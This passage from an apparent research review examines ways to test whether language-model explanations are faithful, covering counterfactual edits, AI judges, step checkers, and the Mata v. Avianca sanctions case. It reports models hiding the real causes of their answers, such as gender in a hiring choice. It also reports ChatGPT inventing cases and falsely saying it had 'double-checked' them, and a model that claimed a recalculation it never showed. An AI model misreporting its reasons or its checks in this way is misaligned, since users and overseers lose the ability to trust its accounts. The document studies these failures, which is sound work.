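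The method can't detect errors that a model keeps repeating. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy will be 0. A model can also repeat the same false account of its reasons, so low entropy isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Changing the reasoning trace

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They changed the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or adding a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related test of whether changes to pivotal steps carry through to the answer.

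Suppose a model is calculating how much paint a room needs and writes that the room has four walls. A researcher then changes "four" to "three". If the model still recommends enough paint for four walls, the written step may not have determined its answer. But the model could also have corrected the error, or taken the number of walls from the original question. Levy and colleagues' experiment, which deleted sentences from traces, had the same problem when the deleted information was repeated elsewhere.

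If the answer does change, the step had some influence, though other influences may still be missing from the trace. Users of commercial chatbots can't run these tests, since they can't edit the trace. A developer could publish the results, but a reviewer couldn't tell from an average over many test questions whether the explanation they are reading is faithful.

### Changing the question

However, users can edit the question. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

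Their method automates this comparison. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. GPT-4o then reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as reasons.

This gives two numbers for each concept. One is its causal effect, which measures how far a change in the concept shifts the model's answers. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) is its probability after the change, the effect is

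Σ *P*′(*y*) ln [*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)],

averaged over the different changes. In the nursing example, swapping the sexes raises the first candidate's share from 26% to 70%, so the effect is 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. A change that made no difference would score 0. The other number is the share of explanations that cite the concept, which for gender was 0.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they tend to cite those with the smallest. Matton and colleagues tested three models, all since superseded, on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals.

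| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medicine | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's explanations were more faithful than those of the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

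A single score can also be misleading. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model has to say which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5's score was fairly high, at 0.72, yet its explanations mentioned the men's wealth only 2% of the time, although wealth affected its answers nearly as much as what the men were doing (0.28 against 0.37). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.45 on the same question, even though each of the three concepts had an effect of only 0.03. Its explanations had almost nothing to correlate with, so the score probably depends a good deal on the statistical model, which estimates each question's score partly from the other questions.

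The results for individual concepts are more useful. In a medical question about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less. A layperson couldn't have guessed this from the explanations, but could have found it by deleting one detail at a time and asking the question again.

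Testing each version once often isn't enough. In the nursing example, the model would choose the woman both times with a probability of 0.74 × 0.70, or 52%. A model that picked candidates at random would do the same 25% of the time, so seeing this result once is only weak evidence of bias. The method can also miss a cause when two details carry related information.

### Asking what would reverse the answer

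A reviewer who doesn't know which fact to change can ask the model. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested such answers from ten open-weight models in the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, for example by deciding whether a film review was positive. It then made the smallest edit it expected to reverse that classification, and classified the edited text. The researchers counted the edit as faithful if the classification changed.

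Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the instructions required the model to identify the main reasons for its classification before making the edit, its edits were smaller and more often changed words that people had marked as evidence, but they reversed the classification less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that prompting can make explanations appear more convincing without making them more faithful. However, no people rated the explanations, so "convincing" refers only to the automatic measures.

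A successful edit shows that the model can predict its own behaviour in one case. It doesn't show that the edited words caused the original answer, since adding a harsh enough sentence would make almost any positive review negative.

Anyone can try this with a chatbot. The man with the sore knee could ask what would have to be different for the chatbot to approve of daily ibuprofen. If the answer is that he would have to be off lisinopril, he can describe the same case without lisinopril in a new chat. If the chatbot still advises against ibuprofen, its first explanation was incomplete at best. Lisinopril may still have been a real reason, because daily ibuprofen has other risks, and any one of them might be enough for the chatbot to advise against it.

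### AI judges and the wording of the question

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines cases where a decision has several reasons, each sufficient on its own. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A small open-weight model, Gemma-4-12B, explained only that the family's assets were too high. This is one of the real grounds for the decision, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would still be rejected for owning the home.

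Arunkumar V calls an explanation valid if one could reverse the decision by changing the facts it names, without changing what the person is asking for. When the reasons for a denial have no facts in common, a valid explanation must name at least one fact from each reason. Because the decisions came from written rules, such as those for food assistance and student aid, a program could determine exactly which explanations were valid. This definition is narrower than support, and it doesn't depend on how the model that wrote the explanation works, since the rules determined the decision.

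Three other models, given the case and the rules, then each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. They gave separate ratings for whether the explanation's reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed, and how good it was overall.

The study uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each rating separated valid explanations from invalid ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation is rated higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose a judge rates two valid explanations 5 and 4, and two invalid ones 4 and 2. The valid explanation is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs and tied in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Random ratings would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

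| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would changing the named facts work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The low figures in the first column don't by themselves mean the judges were wrong, because an explanation can be true and still invalid. But the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 for truth, and these ratings were also close to chance (0.54 to 0.56) at identifying which explanations named a reason the rule system had recorded for the denial.

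The second question's better results are less surprising, because it nearly restates the definition of validity. One of the three judges still did poorly on it, and Arunkumar V could tell only because the program had calculated the right answers. The order of the questions also mattered. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC on a sample of 700 explanations was 0.89 when it rated only overall quality, and 0.94 when it had just answered the question about changing the facts.

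The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to ask AI judges precise questions. It cites evidence that these judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. It also criticises the usual practice of validating AI judges by comparing their ratings with people's. That comparison would be especially unhelpful for faithfulness if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people judge it by plausibility.

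Arunkumar V didn't test the questions on lay reviewers. The study's simulated readers were language models, and Arunkumar V states that their results aren't evidence about how people read explanations. A person can ask, "If I changed exactly this, would the decision change?", but often won't know the rules well enough to answer.

Changing the wording to ask for every rule behind a denial may help more. When Arunkumar V did this, the share of valid explanations rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open-weight models with the most room to improve. The strongest commercial models already gave valid explanations at least 92% of the time and improved by at most 5 points. Asking three smaller models exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. So "Are there any other reasons?" looks like a good question for someone who has just been given a reason for a denial.

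### Finding the first faulty step

A model can also test for support by checking another model's reasoning step by step. Some checkers are process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution, and others are chat models instructed to check the steps. To test a checker, benchmarks usually require it to give the number of the first faulty step or say that there is none. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LSR-Ben* that benchmarks require only the first error because it is often unclear whether a later step that relies on it is itself wrong.

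A checker's F1 score is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of sound solutions it accepts and *b* is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first faulty step. The score is low if either share is low. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a plain average of 49 for the two shares but an F1 score of only 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures imply that the model accepted about 98% of sound solutions and found the first faulty step in about 1% of flawed ones.

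Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems and compared checkers' scores on them with the same checkers' scores on ProcessBench, an established mathematics benchmark. The three chat models in the table ran in reasoning mode.

| Checker | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
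| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.4 |

Good results in school and competition mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how well a checker would handle a question about drugs, and they don't guarantee success in harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues had experts mark 200 solutions that three leading models of 2025 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. The same process reward model scored 37.3 on these. GPT-5 did best with 69.7, while weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. *GPRM* (2026) describes Agent Error Bench, which extends the task from written solutions to records of an AI agent's actions, for instance while shopping online. The checker has to find the first critical error in each record.

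Non-experts need the most help with errors that take outside knowledge to recognise. The four best process reward models in Sun and colleagues' study missed an average of 67% of these errors, compared with 29% for the four best chat models with their reasoning modes off. GPT-5.5 missed only 16%, but in another 34% of the solutions with such errors, it flagged an earlier step that was correct. People find the task hard too, as the three trained annotators fully agreed on only 76% of the solutions in the final set.

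A reviewer may need only a warning that an explanation contains an error, without its exact location. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the first error in 51% of flawed solutions and flagged an earlier step in another 24%, so it flagged at least 75% of them. Its F1 score implies that it also flagged roughly 16% of sound solutions. If 20% of an AI's explanations contained an error, a flagged explanation would have about a 54% chance of containing one, and an unflagged explanation about a 7% chance. These are rough averages, and the model did noticeably worse on chemistry and deductive logic than on most other subjects.

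## Questioning and checking in everyday use

An AI checker helps only the people who think to use one. Experiments are a poor guide to how many people would, because participants know that someone is studying how they handle an AI's answers. Court records and chatbot companies' logs give some idea of what people do outside experiments.

### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because a treaty, the Montreal Convention, sets a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so in early 2023 he turned to a version of ChatGPT that is now long outdated.

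According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings, and for "more cases". *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief defending Schwartz, adds that ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" each time he asked for specific support, and supplied what it called a brief excerpt. Six of the cases that Schwartz cited to the court didn't exist.

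These requests for case law were a poor test of whether the argument had support, because the prompts had already fixed the conclusion that the cases had to reach, much as a client might assign a consultant the answer. In the prompts Castel quotes, the user never asks ChatGPT whether any court had rejected the argument.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT directly about *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases. Hackaday's *ChatGPT v. The Legal System* (2023) reproduces the exchange. ChatGPT said the case was real. When he asked for its source, it apologised for any confusion and claimed that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case existed and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also said the other cases were real. Nothing in the reply shows that it checked anything, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 said it would recalculate and then showed no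 recalculation.

It isn't clear that this exchange fooled him. In *Affidavit*, Schwartz (2023) swore in May that ChatGPT had provided its legal source and "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggests that he had believed it. In June he said instead that he had asked the question only after a court order of 4 May made him doubt the cases, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. The brief by Maulsby and colleagues contains both versions. They wrote in one passage that Schwartz asked the questions after the order, and in another that he saw no need at the time to doubt ChatGPT's assurance. Castel counted the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

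The case is therefore weaker evidence about probing than retellings such as Hackaday's suggest. Hackaday's came out before the June account and presents the question as Schwartz's only attempt at a check. If the June account is true, he judged the reply correctly, but only because the court had already questioned the cases. On either account, nothing in the answers themselves indicated that the cases were fake.

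### What a lookup would have shown

Looking up almost any detail of *Varghese* would have shown that it was fake. The citation "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, which publishes decisions of the federal appeals courts. The right-hand column comes from Castel's findings.

| Detail in *Varghese* | What is really there |
|---|---|
| Citation, 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar*, a different court's decision, which begins on page 1291 |
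| Docket number, 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| A party named Varghese | Nobody of that name in the court's electronic records, which begin in 2010 |
| Supporting case, *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* | No such case; *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* is at that citation |
| Supporting case, *El Al v. Tseng* | A real case, but without the words that *Varghese* quotes from it |

The last row shows the hardest kind of error to catch. Someone who checked only that *El Al v. Tseng* existed would have been reassured. Schwartz testified that he had found two of ChatGPT's cases on his firm's database, so he had some reassurance of this kind.

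Schwartz also testified that he had looked up *Varghese* and couldn't find it. This independent check worked, but he explained away the result. He told the court he had thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up. Castel couldn't establish whether Schwartz searched before the first filing in March or only before the one in April, when the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the cases.

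Schwartz had another chance to spot the invented cases in April. Avianca's lawyers had reported that they couldn't find most of the cases, and the judge had ordered Mata's side to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text. Its version of *Varghese* refers to a claim over the death of George Varghese, then describes a passenger named Anish Varghese who missed a flight because of overbooking. Another invented decision cites itself as a precedent. A reader with no legal training could have noticed either problem.

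Schwartz received his law degree in 1991 and had practised since 1992. He was unfamiliar with federal bankruptcy law, so he might have struggled to judge the legal argument, but he could have looked up the citations on a free website without that knowledge, and he admitted knowing that such sites existed. By his own account, he had misunderstood the AI, which he took for a "super search engine". A lack of subject expertise was therefore not the main cause here.

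His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the March filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court, checked even less. He read it for style and grammar but didn't open any of the cases. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca asked any questions when he later signed the affidavit submitting the copies. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, and wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after the first challenge.

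### Counting fabricated citations

The problem has since become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database grew by about five entries a day both before and after May, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

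Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. He makes some exceptions, at his discretion, for decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The court often infers AI use from the errors, and 42 of the 50 newest entries in early May list the AI tool only as "Implied". Charlotin also offers an automated reference checker that he developed from the database, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

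Those 50 entries give a rough idea of who gets caught. People representing themselves account for 28 and lawyers for 18. Two involve judges (one together with a prosecutor), one involves an arbitrator, and one is unspecified. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent the mistake, but we can't tell whether it makes the mistake rarer without knowing how many people in each group use AI.

People also need to check answers from specialist software. Three of the lawyers' entries name a legal research product instead of a general chatbot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.

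The database records only failures, so nobody can calculate from it how often people who use AI fail to check. The total depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain an invention, and what share of the filings with inventions reach the database. If people made a million such filings, 1% contained an invention, and 22% of those were listed, the database would have 2,200 entries. It would have the same number if people made 100,000 filings, 4.4% contained an invention, and half of those were listed. The first scenario has more than twice as many bad filings (10,000 against 4,400) but a much lower failure rate. Growth in the total could likewise come from more use of AI, more careless use, or more vigilant courts.

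The list also probably favours errors that are easy to prove. Forty of the 50 entries include at least one invented case, while 15 include misrepresented case law. Anyone can show that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a real case doesn't support an argument requires reading it. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to court rules that covers both kinds of error. It requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

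Even these errors come to light partly because opponents in litigation have a reason to check each other's filings. The airline's lawyers were the first to report that they couldn't find the cases Mata's lawyers had cited. The man asking about ibuprofen has no opponent checking his chatbot's claims. The database records what people filed but not what they asked the AI beforehand, so it can't show how many of them had questioned the AI and been reassured.

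### Questions in ordinary conversations

Chatbot companies can see the questions users ask. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. (A footnote gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake.) Claude Sonnet 4 classified each conversation by which of 11 behaviours the user showed. Three of these concern evaluation: questioning Claude's reasoning, checking facts and identifying missing context.

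In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. Anthropic calls this iteration and refinement. These conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the others to include a question about Claude's reasoning. Since no rate can exceed 100%, at most 18% of the others included such a question, and probably far fewer.

Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation, ask follow-up questions and push back. Its data don't show that doing so makes users more critical, only that the two are correlated, as Anthropic acknowledges. Part of the correlation may also follow from how the two are defined, because a user who asks Claude to explain its reasoning is already not just accepting the first reply.

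The results for artifacts, meaning outputs such as code, documents and interactive tools, are more revealing. About one conversation in eight involved them.

| Behaviour | Conversations with artifacts, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Iterating and refining | +9.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
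| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |

The smaller group had 1,209 conversations, so even the 3.1-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Users who were making something went back and forth with Claude more than other users did, but questioned it less. Much of this iteration may be requests to shorten a paragraph or change a colour, which don't test whether an answer is right.

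Anthropic suggests that people may question an output less when it looks finished. Schwartz similarly said he trusted the invented cases because they came with captions, judges' names and detailed facts. But users may also have tested their outputs elsewhere, for instance by running the code, or made things for which factual accuracy matters less.

The study probably overstates how often people question Claude in general, because it left out conversations without several exchanges, including those where someone read one answer and left. However, the logs don't record checking outside the chat, so a user who checks a medicine leaflet without mentioning it looks the same in the data as one who believes everything.

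The classification is also a weak point, because Anthropic reports no comparison with human judgements of the same behaviours. It found that the results were stable across days of the week and six languages, but a classifier that missed half of all challenges would also give stable results. Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and users who followed its advice to stay in the conversation would use that product more. The findings about artifacts are less flattering to its users, which counts a little in the study's favour, but outsiders can't check any of the results without access to the conversations.

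The study's largest limitation for judging explanations is that it didn't record whether Claude's answers were right, so it can't show whether users questioned wrong answers more than right ones, or whether their questions exposed any errors. It does help estimate how much the laboratory results would matter in practice. Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment were told to question the AI, and probing visibly helped in about one in five of the cases where its direct answer was wrong. If only one user in ten questioned a wrong answer, with the same success rate, questioning would expose about 2% of the errors. The figure would be higher if people concentrated their questions on doubtful answers, but in the experiment where participants could search the web, they were no more likely to question the chatbot when it was wrong.

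### What people say about their checking

Asking people whether they check would capture checking that logs don't record, but people may overstate how much they check. In the planning experiment on clarifying questions, most participants said they checked regularly, yet they seldom asked the AI to check anything. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, since participants could also check a requirement by reading it on the screen.

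Schwartz's statements show a similar gap, although he had a reason to present himself well. He swore in his affidavit that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his legal research. When the judge asked at the hearing what research it had been supplementing, Schwartz mentioned the two cases he had found on his firm's database, then agreed that ChatGPT had been his research rather than a supplement to it.
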